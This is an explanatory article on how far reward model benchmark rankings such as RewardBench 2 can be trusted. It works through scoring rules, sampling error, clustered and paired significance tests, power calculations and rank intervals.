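# How far reward model benchmark rankings can be trusted: sampling noise, test reuse and prediction of policy quality

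## What does a reward model benchmark measure, and what does a rank on it claim?

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is. Researchers and companies use that score to choose among a language model's answers, or to train the language model to give better ones. Dozens of reward models are public, and developers compare them by running each one on a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with responses whose quality has already been checked. Leaderboards then rank the models by how often they give the better response the higher score.

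### How a reward model learns

The raw material is a pile of comparisons. A person (or sometimes another language model) sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. The picked response becomes the "chosen" one and the other the "rejected" one. Developers then take a copy of an existing language model, replace the final layer, which would normally predict the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number, and train the result on these pairs. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, the paper that introduced the benchmark RewardBench, set out the standard recipe. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests, which turns two scores into a probability. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, then

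P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The predicted probability that one response is preferred to the other depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for a response that leads by 1 and 95% for one that leads by 3. The penalty for each training pair is log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. Training lowers the average penalty over tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs.

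Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing in the formula, so a reward of 4.5 means little by itself, and raw scores from two different reward models are not comparable. Accuracy benchmarks therefore use the order of the responses and mostly ignore the gaps between their scores, so a narrow success usually counts as much as a clear one. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave one reward model three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct explanation, which mentions quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" is wrong, but it scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66. The model would pass a benchmark that paired the correct sentence with the short wrong one, by a margin of 0.01, but fail one that paired it with the long wrong one.

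Some reward models on the leaderboards are instead generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement, often with reasoning, and then name a winner or give a grade.

### What people use the scores for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change, so all the benefit comes from selection. The reward model therefore has to rank the best response first, but how it orders the others hardly matters.

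The other main use of a reward model is training a language model, which in this setting is called the policy. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy close to where it started. This cycle repeats many times, so the reward model's earlier scores influence the responses it scores later.

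DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a policy without a separate reward model. It takes a fixed set of chosen and rejected responses and raises the probability of the chosen ones relative to the rejected ones. Developers may still use a reward model to filter the data beforehand. A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model. Its implicit reward for a response y to a prompt x is β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π is the trained policy, π_ref is the model it started from and β is a constant. The prompt term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. Because DPO policies can score responses this way, the first RewardBench leaderboard includes chat models trained with DPO.

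### From one test item to a score

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to that benchmark, has 1,865 prompts. It is the best one to examine in detail because its construction and leaderboard code are both public. One of its math items gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. Of the four responses provided, one correctly works out that the triangle is acute and scalene. The other three call it obtuse, two of them after asserting that 80° is more than 90°.

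The reward model scores each response separately and gets the point only if the correct response scores highest. Suppose it gives 2.1 to the correct response and 1.4, 0.2 and 2.3 to the wrong ones. It gets no point, even though it scored the correct response above two of the three wrong ones. Random guessing among four responses scores 25% on average, compared with 50% on a benchmark with two responses per prompt. Malik and colleagues chose this format partly because the lower baseline leaves more room between good models and guessing. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on this benchmark than on the first RewardBench, though harder prompts also contributed to the drop.

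Generative models need a separate procedure, and Malik and colleagues tried two. They either showed the model all four responses and asked for the best, or asked it to grade each response alone from 1 to 10, with partial credit when the correct response tied for the top grade. For each model, they report the higher of the two scores.

The prompts fall into six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What sets the correct response apart | Points of final score per prompt |
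|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | 0.035 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 0.104 |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right answer | 0.091 |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as a rubric requires | 0.037 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question that the user put | 0.034 |
| Ties | 102 | Several answers are correct, and all should beat every wrong one | not a simple count |

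The final score is the plain mean of the six domain scores, regardless of how many prompts each domain has. The top model in the 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.6, 66.3, 77.6, 96.7, 98.4 and 81.2 in the order of the table, which averages to 84.1. Because the domains are weighted equally, one more correct answer in precise instruction following raises the final score three times as much as one more in Focus (last column). Precise instruction following, Math and Ties together contain under a quarter of the prompts but make up half of the score.

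Ties needs its own scoring rule because its prompts have more than one correct response. "Name a color of the rainbow", for example, has seven. The score depends on whether every right answer beats every wrong one, and on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Unlike the rest of the benchmark, Ties therefore takes the size of the gaps into account, and a model loses credit for putting "red" far above "green".

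About 70% of the prompts are unreleased queries from real users, which Malik and colleagues checked for overlap with twenty common evaluations. People wrote some of the responses, and 20 language models generated the rest. The "correct" response is more certain to be the best of the four in some domains than in others. For precise instruction following, a small program checks each constraint. For math, the team took a majority vote among model answers and then verified every item by hand. It also checked every safety item by hand. In Factuality, two language models had to agree on the label, and people did spot checks. For Focus, the team made the wrong responses by having a model answer a slightly rewritten version of the user's prompt. It verified that this method works but did not check each item. Factuality and Focus are the two largest domains and together contain just over half of the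 prompts.

### The other benchmarks in use

The first RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. Lambert and colleagues took most of the prompts from existing evaluation sets for chat, safety, code and math, so those prompts were public before the benchmark was released.

RM-Bench, from Liu and colleagues, tests whether a reward model can detect small errors and ignore surface style. For most items, the same language model wrote both the correct and the wrong response. Each response comes in three styles (short, long, and long with formatting), so each prompt gives nine comparisons. In the hardest comparisons, the wrong response has the more attractive style.

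*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 18,000 pairs of responses to prompts from real users in 49 scenarios. It also has a best-of-N set, in which a reward model must score the winning response above every losing one on a list. The labels come from GPT-4's grades, which agreed with human annotators on a sample of pairs about 75% of the time for helpfulness and 78% for harmlessness. A reward model that matched the labels perfectly would therefore still disagree with people fairly often.

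Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), has two parts. The first measures a reward model's agreement with human preferences, using 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The second measures whether a reward model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, using 2,555 prompts from established tests with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single language model.

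### What the public tables show in late 2026

Researchers still use these benchmarks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) tested its models on RewardBench 2, PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a related benchmark for language models that act as judges. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) used eight suites, including both versions of RewardBench. New specialised benchmarks also keep appearing, such as *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which is for reward models that grade long research reports.

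Nearly all the results are reported as scores without a measure of uncertainty. Ai2, the institute behind both versions of RewardBench, runs their leaderboard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Its table for RewardBench 2 lists a row number, the model's name and type, the final score to two decimals and the six domain scores, but no error bars or range of plausible ranks. The rank is the row number after the code sorts by score, and the numbering restarts from 1 when a reader filters by model type. When a model lacks a score in some domain, the code averages the domains it does have, so the final scores in neighbouring rows may be based on different prompts. The leaderboard for the first RewardBench is frozen, and according to the notes on the Hugging Face page, many of its top models had trained on contaminated data.

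Papers do little better at reporting uncertainty. The main table of Su and colleagues gives scores to two decimals without error bars. In its RewardBench 2 math column, two models score 54.10 and 54.64, a difference of one correct answer on 183 prompts (99 versus 100). PPE includes confidence measures, but they describe how confidently a reward model ranks 20 chatbots, and it gives no error bar for the reward model's own accuracy.

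Scores reported for the same benchmark can cover different parts of it. The "overall" RewardBench 2 score in Su and colleagues' main table is the mean of Safety and Math alone. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes Ties, sets aside 100 prompts from each of the other domains for development and tests on the rest, which leaves 60 prompts for precise instruction following. Neither paper's score is comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

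### Three things a rank can mean

"Model A ranks above model B" may mean only that A scored higher on these exact prompts with these exact responses. The scores and a rerun with the same code and settings are enough to support that claim. It is usually safe, but less so for generative models, whose verdicts can change from run to run (*Beyond Rubrics* averages three runs). Hardly anyone cares about this claim for its own sake, because the best responses to these 1,865 prompts are already known.

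More often the writer means that A would also beat B on new prompts of the same kind. The test prompts are then a sample from a larger pool, so one also needs to estimate the chance error from drawing these prompts and not others. In the 2025 results for RewardBench 2, the models in 8th to 15th place all scored between 75.3 and 76.7, while the chance error in a single score at that level is around one point. Even when the chance error is small, one needs some reason to believe that nobody tuned or selected the models by their scores on this test set, and that its prompts didn't leak into their training data.

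The strongest reading of A ranking above B is that A would give a better policy. Frick and colleagues call this the ultimate test of a reward model. Testing it directly means training a language model with each reward model, or filtering its outputs, and measuring the results. They built PPE because doing this for every candidate is too expensive. Better statistics on the test set can't replace the experiment, because the benchmark's responses are fixed and mostly come from other language models, while a policy in training produces its own and changes them as it learns what scores well. The intended use of the reward model also matters. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote both versions of RewardBench, told VentureBeat in *Your AI models are failing in production* that users can pick the best model for their domain from RewardBench 2 for selecting outputs or filtering data. For PPO, where high-scoring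 reward models sometimes trained poor policies, Malik and colleagues advise against just taking the top model and recommend using its training recipe in one's own setup instead.

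## How large is the sampling error in a benchmark score?

The top model in the RewardBench 2 results scored 66.3% on the 160 prompts that test precise instruction following. It would probably have scored slightly higher or lower on a different 160 prompts of the same kind. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) raises the possibility that a model got such a result through luck in the choice of questions. The standard error measures how far this luck typically moves a score.

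### One domain

Let p be a reward model's true accuracy, the share of all prompts of a given kind on which it would score the correct response highest. On one randomly chosen prompt it gets 1 point with probability p and 0 points with probability 1 − p. Its average is p, and its variance (the average squared distance from that average) is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent results add up, so the total over n prompts has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root gives the standard error:

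SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true p is unknown, so we use the observed accuracy instead. For instruction following, this gives a standard error of √(0.663 × 0.337/160) = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points. When sampling errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The 95% interval is therefore 66.3% ± 7.3 percentage points, or about 59% to 74%.

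The error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many. Reducing it to one point at this accuracy would take more than 2,200 prompts, more than RewardBench 2 has across all its domains. The error also depends on the accuracy. On 100 prompts, it is 5.0 points for a model at 50%, 4.0 at 80% and 1.4 at 98%.

### The six-domain average

The six domains of RewardBench 2 contain different prompts, so one can treat their chance errors as independent and add their variances. Averaging the six scores divides the variance of their sum by 36, which gives

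SE(final) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE₆²)/6

The table works this out for the top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from the scores and prompt counts that Malik and colleagues report.

| Domain | Score | Standard error (points) | Share of prompts | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 1.7 | 25.5% | 6.5% |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3 | 3.7 | 8.6% | 33.1% |
| Math | 77.6 | 3.1 | 9.8% | 22.5% |
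| Safety | 96.7 | 0.8 | 24.1% | 1.7% |
| Focus | 98.4 | 0.6 | 26.5% | 0.8% |
| Ties | 81.2 | 3.9 | 5.5% | 35.5% |

The six squared errors sum to 42.2, so the standard error of the final score is √42.2 / 6, or about 1.08 points. The final score is 84.1, with a 95% interval of ±2.1 points, or 82.0 to 86.2.

Putting all 1,865 prompts into the formula for a single accuracy gives an error of about 0.7 points. This is a third too small because it is the error of a different score, the pooled accuracy. That score would be about 88.7%, because pooling gives most of the weight to the large domains, and two of those are easy for this model.

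Precise instruction following, Math and Ties contain 24% of the prompts but produce 91% of the variance, because they have few prompts for their weight and their scores are further from 100%. The average is as precise as an accuracy of 88.7% measured on about 850 prompts. Adding 495 Focus prompts would leave the error at 1.08, while adding 445 prompts to double the size of the three small domains would reduce it to 0.80. Dividing the existing 1,865 prompts equally among the domains would reduce it nearly as much.

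The error changes little from one model to another. Even a model at 50% in every domain would have an error of only 1.4 points. A reader can attach "give or take two points, or a bit more" to any final score on this leaderboard without doing the sum again. (Deciding whether one model beats another takes a different calculation, a paired comparison on the same prompts.)

The Ties row is an approximation because the Ties score depends partly on the gaps between responses, so it isn't a proportion of prompts passed. If each prompt contributes a value between 0 and 1, then p(1 − p) is the largest variance possible for an average of p, and the true error is smaller than the table shows. Even if Ties had no chance error, the final error would still be 0.87. The approximation could be too small if parts of the Ties score use only some of the 102 prompts. Doubling the Ties variance would raise the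 final error to 1.26. An exact figure requires the results for each prompt.

### Does a fixed test set have sampling error?

Everyone who runs RewardBench 2 uses the same prompts and responses, and a reward model that outputs a number will give nearly the same numbers on every run. One could therefore object that nothing in the score is random and an error bar makes no sense.

The sampling error in a benchmark score depends on which prompts the claim covers. In survey statistics, drawing n items without replacement from a pool of N multiplies the usual sampling variance by 1 − n/N. If the claim is only about the prompts in the benchmark, n equals N and the error is zero. If it is about the prompts that users will write next year, N is practically unlimited, so the factor is close to 1 and the whole standard error applies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explicitly takes the second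 view. It treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a "super-population", an unseen and unlimited supply of similar questions, so the score estimates the skill that the test is meant to measure.

A better objection is that the prompts weren't randomly drawn from any population. Malik and colleagues started with about 3,000 good prompts and cut them to 1,865 by checking and filtering. In Factuality they dropped around 30% of the items because two language models disagreed about which response was accurate, and disputed items are probably harder than average. The super-population is then the set of prompts that would pass the same filters, and the standard error measures only the error from which of those prompts happened to be drawn. Any difference between that set and a user's own prompts adds a separate error, which doesn't shrink as n grows. The ±2.1 points is therefore the minimum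 uncertainty about how the model will do on a user's own prompts.

### Comparisons that share a prompt

The formula also assumes that items are independent. That is reasonable for RewardBench 2, where each prompt and its four responses produce one point. RM-Bench has three styles of each response, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. *Beyond Rubrics* counts 1,327 prompts, which makes 11,943 comparisons, but a reward model that gets one comparison wrong may well get others from the same prompt wrong too. The correctness half of PPE also takes several comparisons from each prompt. Frick and colleagues sample five pairs of one correct and one incorrect response from the same pool of 32.

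Statisticians call such groups clusters. If each cluster has m items, and the scores of two items in the same cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of the average grows by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The standard error is unchanged if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1 the design effect is m, so nine comparisons on one prompt give only as much information as one. For a model at 70% on RM-Bench, the standard error is 0.4 points if all 11,943 comparisons are independent, 0.9 if ρ is 0.5, and 1.3 if ρ is 1. For a model at 62% on one of PPE's five correctness tests, which has 512 prompts, the standard error ranges from 1.0 points if ρ is 0 to 2.1 if ρ is 1. Four language models wrote PPE's responses, and the same test question can appear with responses from more than one of them, which would add a little more clustering.

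In practice, ρ varies a great deal. Miller computed clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests with grouped questions. On RACE-H, which has a few questions per reading passage, the clustered error was 1.10 times the naive one. On MGSM, which repeats 250 math questions in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, it was 3.05 times as large.

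*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the design effect by drawing many small tests from large pools of results. One pool was GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems in which each template yields many variants with changed names and numbers. Scores on 100-problem tests had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The correlation between variants of the same template was about 0.74. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, the clusters are software repositories, and the typical correlation within a repository was only 0.034. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories, instead of at random from all twelve, raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

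Three styles of the same answer look more like variants of a template than like tasks from one repository, which probably raises ρ on RM-Bench. However, a reward model that favours long, formatted answers lowers ρ, because it wins the comparisons where the correct answer has that style and loses those where the wrong answer has it. The net effect has to be measured, which is easily done by averaging the nine results for each prompt and computing the standard error of the 1,327 averages. Miller gives a general formula for clusters of unequal size, which adds a term to the naive variance for every pair of items from the same cluster.

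In RM-Bench too, the smallest domain contributes most to the sampling error. *Beyond Rubrics* averages RM-Bench scores over four domains, the smallest of which, Chat, has only 129 prompts. A model that scores 70% on Chat has a standard error of 1.3 points if the comparisons for each prompt are independent and 4.0 points if they are perfectly correlated.

RewardBench 2 may have some less visible clustering. For precise instruction following, Malik and colleagues took all four responses to a prompt from a single language model, and they used only five models in total. If they used them equally, each model wrote the responses for 32 prompts. Results on those prompts may be correlated, because some models' violations may be easier to spot than others'. If the correlation were as low as the one for SWE-bench repositories, the design effect would be about 2, and the standard error for the domain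 would rise from 3.7 to 5.4 points. The 5.4 is only an illustration, but it is relevant to anyone who wants to score a sixth model's outputs. Clustered standard errors wouldn't help much with so few clusters. In Qiu's tests with 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the score for the full pool only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised that to 85%, still short of 95%.

### Judges that change their verdicts

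Generative reward models sample their judgements one word at a time, so their verdicts can change from run to run. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists differences in hardware and evaluation procedure as causes of variation between runs.

Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts. Let x be the probability that the judge gets a particular prompt right, over many runs. The variance of the score is then

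(Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)])/n

where E[…] is the average over prompts. The first part comes from the choice of prompts and the second from the judge's own inconsistency. For a single run with right-or-wrong scoring, the two parts always add up to p(1 − p)/n. The standard errors above therefore already include the judge's inconsistency, and nobody should add it a second time. But a judge's score can move even on a fixed test set, and so can its rank.

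Suppose a judge gives one verdict 80% of the time and the other 20% on a quarter of the prompts, and is consistent on the rest. The average of x(1 − x) is then 0.04, and the judge's score on the 160 instruction-following prompts would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs. If the judge were equally inconsistent in all six domains, its final score would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a leaderboard with two decimals would show a different number after almost every run.

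Repeating the run reduces this part of the error. In one of Miller's examples, where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, three runs cut the total variance to five ninths of its original size. No number of runs can cut it below a third, because that third comes from the choice of prompts. Runs on the same prompt are not independent, so one should average them for each prompt and compute the standard error from those averages. *Beyond Rubrics* tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash three times on 60 instruction-following prompts with the temperature (the setting for randomness in word choice) at 0.7, and the average score was 45.0%. Treating the 180 verdicts as independent would give a standard error of 3.7 points, while a single run of the 60 prompts would give 6.4. The true error lies between the two, but the paper's tables don't give the spread between runs needed to calculate it.

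Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make the judge consistent. In the same example, a judge that answers true or false would then always give the answer it previously gave more often. The variance between runs disappears, but every x becomes 0 or 1, so the variance between prompts triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for one ordinary run, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. The average can also change. If x was spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%. When a judge picks the winner without reasoning first, a better option is to use the probability it gives to the correct choice as the score, which removes the inconsistency without changing the judge.

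Malik and colleagues give judges partial credit for tied grades (half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter when all four tie). This lowers the variance, so the formula for right-or-wrong scores overstates the sampling error. For example, a judge that guessed would average 25% with the full error, but one that gave every response the same grade would score exactly 25% on any set of prompts. Malik and colleagues also publish the higher of the results from two prompting methods, which inflates the score. If both methods are equally good and each result varies by 0.6 points between runs, this adds about 0.3 points on average.

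### Intervals for a domain of about 100 prompts

The ±1.96 rule depends on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Miller recommends it for evaluations with many questions, and suggests reporting the standard error in parentheses after the score, along with the number of questions. In that format, the top row would read 84.1 (1.1), with 1,865 prompts.

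Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on the central limit theorem (CLT) are too narrow for small tests. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the 95% CLT intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test's results, also fell short.

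The standard 95% confidence interval, which relies on a normal approximation, is least reliable for scores near 0% or 100%. A model with 98 correct answers out of 100 gets an interval of 95.3% to 100.7%, which includes impossible values. With 100 out of 100, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model's true accuracy is known exactly.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a single accuracy. The first is the Wilson interval, which contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising. With observed accuracy p and z = 1.96, it is

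[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)]/(1 + z²/n)

The second method is Bayesian. It starts by assuming that all accuracies are equally likely. After s correct answers out of n, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and the interval is its middle 95%. For 98 correct out of 100, both methods give 93.0% to 99.4%. For 100 out of 100, the Wilson interval is 96.3% to 100%.

The two papers' advice conflicts less than their titles suggest. They agree about tests with thousands of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a size below which the CLT fails. But Bowyer and colleagues insist on treating each subtask separately, because prompts from different subtasks aren't drawn from the same pool. By that standard, RewardBench 2 is six small tests with 102 to 495 prompts each. For a domain of about 100 prompts with right-or-wrong scoring, the Wilson interval is the sensible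 default. It needs only the score and the number of prompts, and common statistics software includes it. If the prompts come in clusters, the Wilson interval is too narrow, and on a small test so is the interval based on the usual clustered standard error. For small clustered tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own accuracy.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for six reward models in each of its domains. With roughly 1,000 pairs per domain, the intervals are about ±3 points. The paper concludes that its rankings are statistically robust. That can be true for models many points apart, but intervals this wide give little support for the order of models with similar scores.

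Ties needs a different method because its score isn't a count of successes. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary except for complicated scores, and this is one. The bootstrap would resample the 102 prompts with all their responses, recompute the Ties score each time and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. That interval would probably be slightly too narrow.

The choice of method hardly changes the interval for the final score. One method is to draw an accuracy for each of the six domains from its Beta distribution, average them, and repeat this thousands of times. For the top model, again treating Ties as a proportion, this gives an interval of roughly 81.7 to 86.0, compared with 82.0 to 86.2 from the simple formula.

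## Which differences in rank can the data support?

A final score on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard is uncertain by about two points in either direction, and many neighbouring models are less than half a point apart. Checking whether two models' intervals overlap, as readers often do, is the wrong test for such a gap and can miss differences that the data support quite well.

### Why overlapping intervals mislead

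In the results of Malik and colleagues, the top model got 106 of the 160 prompts on precise instruction following right (66.3%), and the second-placed model, LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, got 87 (54.4%). Their 95% intervals, 59.0% to 73.6% and 46.7% to 62.1%, overlap by three points. But even if the two models' errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is only 5.4 points, and the observed difference of 11.9 points is 2.2 times as large. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 3% of the time. This percentage is the p-value, and it is below the conventional 5% threshold for significance.

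Two scores are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once, so the gap between them can be significant even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. If each score has standard error s, the standard error of their difference is √(s² + s²) = 1.41s, and a gap is significant at the 5% level once it reaches 1.96 × 1.41s = 2.77s. The intervals overlap until the gap reaches 2 × 1.96s = 3.92s.

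The two models also ran on the same prompts. An unusually hard set of prompts lowers both scores, and this shared luck cancels in the difference:

SE(A − B) = √(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on individual prompts. If both models' scores have standard error s, the gap needed for significance is 2.77s when ρ is 0, 1.96s when ρ is 0.5 and 0.88s when ρ is 0.9.

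The correlation depends on which two models are compared, so no single model's error bar can be right for all its comparisons. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes this point about leaderboards in general and computes a standard error for every pair instead. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found correlations from 0.45 to 0.99 between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 multiple-choice questions.

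### Counting the prompts that only one model gets right

For right-or-wrong scoring, the paired comparison needs just two counts. Let b be the number of prompts that only model A gets right, and c the number that only model B gets right. Prompts that both get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference, which is (b − c)/n. If the models are equally good, each of the b + c remaining prompts is a coin flip. The difference b − c then has a standard deviation of √(b + c), which gives McNemar's test, published in 1947:

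z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The published scores determine b − c but not b + c. On the instruction-following prompts, the top model leads by 106 correct answers to 87, so b − c is 19, and the following splits are all consistent with those scores.

| Only the top model right | Only LMUnit right | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 4.4 | below 0.0001 |
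| 30 | 11 | 3.0 | 0.003 |
| 48 | 29 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

The last row is roughly what we would see if the two models' errors were unrelated. In the other rows, the models succeed on more of the same items, so the same two scores give much stronger evidence of a difference.

When b + c is small, it is better to compute the coin-flip probability exactly. The choice of method can matter even on a large test. Kotawala compared two open models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,042 questions from HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion. Their scores differed by 0.46 points, with a p-value of 0.049 from the formula and 0.054 from the exact calculation. These figures imply that exactly one of the models was right on about 550 questions, split roughly 296 to 250. The two p-values fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, so the result is weak evidence that one model is better.

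The final score on RewardBench 2 is an average over domains, so McNemar's test on all the prompts together would test the wrong quantity. A paired comparison of final scores takes the difference between the two models on each prompt (1, 0 or −1) and finds the standard deviation of these differences within each domain, s_d. The standard error of the difference in final scores is then

SE = √(Σ s_d²/n_d)/6

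where n_d is the number of prompts in domain d. For Ties, one bootstraps the difference between the two models' scores instead. All this requires each model's result on each prompt. Miller likewise recommends working from question-level differences rather than from the summary scores.

When one of the models is a generative judge, it helps to average several runs per prompt before taking the differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that in paired comparisons of language models, inconsistency between runs typically adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging can make much smaller differences detectable.

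### How many prompts does a one-point gap need?

A test can fail to find a real difference, so a benchmark designer also has to choose its power, the probability that a true gap of a given size comes out significant. The usual target is 80%. The true gap must then be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, where 0.84 is the extra distance that puts 80% of results beyond the 1.96 line. If the models disagree on a share d of the prompts and the true gap is δ, the number of prompts needed is

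N = 2.80² × (d − δ²)/δ²

If two models disagree on 10% of prompts, detecting a one-point gap between them takes 7.85 × 0.0999/0.0001, or about 7,800 prompts. A two-point gap takes about 1,950. At the same rate of disagreement, the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 are enough to detect a gap in pooled accuracy of about 2.80 × √(0.1/1,865), or 2.1 points.

The final score has less resolution than that. If the top two models' results had a correlation of 0.5 in every domain, the models would disagree on about 10% of prompts overall, but on 25% of instruction-following prompts and 2% of Focus prompts. Disagreements would be disproportionately common in the small domains, where each prompt has more weight in the final score. Under this assumption, the smallest gap in final score detectable with 80% power is about 3.0 points. Detecting a one-point gap would take nine times as many prompts in every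 domain, or nearly 17,000 in total. Detecting the 0.2-point gap between 8th and 9th place would take several hundred thousand.

A significant gap can still fall short of the 80% power standard. If the true gap on HellaSwag were the observed 0.46 points, a new test of the same size would find a significant difference only about half the time. Kotawala divides the number of questions available by the number needed for 80% power at the observed gap, and calls a pair unresolved when this ratio is below 1. The ratio is about one half for the HellaSwag pair. For a single pair, it contains the same information as the p-value but is easier to interpret in terms of benchmark size.

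By this standard, many published comparisons are unresolved. Kotawala compared five open language models on four tests and found 11 of the 40 pairs unresolved. These were all seven pairs within 2 points and four of the ten pairs between 2 and 5 points apart. Every pair more than 5 points apart was resolved. In the MMLU-Pro top ten, four of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved despite the test's 12,032 questions. The size of the gap was a poor guide there. Resolving the 1.7 points between second and third place takes 778 questions, but resolving the 1.9 points between fifth and sixth takes 5,786, because the correlation is 0.93 for the first pair and only 0.45 for the second. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks in another public model comparison were not significant after correction for multiple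 comparisons.

Most published power calculators assume that each model is tested on a separate sample, and they are easy to adapt incorrectly to shared prompts. Comparing models with accuracies of 65% and 60% on shared prompts requires 1,028 questions if the correlation ρ between their scores is 0.3. Cohen's textbook formula and two widely used programs, G*Power and R's pwr package, give 736 questions per model. Multiplying 736 by 1 − ρ to account for pairing gives 515, about half the number needed. This corrects the variance of one model's score, but the comparison depends on the variance of the difference between the two scores, and both models contribute to that variance.

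### From pairs to rank intervals

A table of 21 models contains 210 pairs. If all 21 were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about ten false differences on average. A rank interval combines many pairwise tests into one statement about a model's place while controlling this error. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, construct the interval for one model, here called J, as follows (with 1 as the best rank):

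1. Compare J with every other model on the same prompts. For each opponent, compute one p-value for the claim that the opponent is better than J and another for the claim that it is worse.
2. Allow an error rate of 2.5% for all the "better" claims together and 2.5% for all the "worse" claims together.
3. Apply Holm's correction to each group. With 20 opponents, sort the p-values and compare the smallest with 0.025/20, the next with 0.025/19, and so on. Stop at the first that is too large and accept only the claims before it.
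4. The best rank J can have is 1 plus the number of models shown to be better. The worst is 21 minus the number shown to be worse.

If four models are shown to be better than J and two are shown to be worse, J's interval runs from 5th to 19th place. Each of the other models could rank above or below J, so each adds one place to the interval.

The simpler Bonferroni correction would compare every p-value with 0.025/20. Holm's version raises this threshold after each accepted claim, because one fewer claim could still be false. It keeps the same guarantee however the tests are correlated, which matters here because every test involves J.

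The interval these steps produce for a model has marginal coverage, meaning that it contains that model's true rank with at least 95% probability. In a table of 21 such intervals, about one could miss on average. Simultaneous coverage is stronger because it means that all 21 intervals are correct together with at least 95% probability. Applying Holm's correction once to all 420 directional claims (two for each pair of models) gives simultaneous coverage but makes the intervals wider.

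Marginal coverage is enough for a reader who wants to know the rank of a model they already use, but a reader who singles out a model because it ranks first needs simultaneous coverage, since selecting for a high score favours lucky models as well as good ones. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) gives this reason for preferring simultaneous intervals whenever the ranking decides which models get attention.

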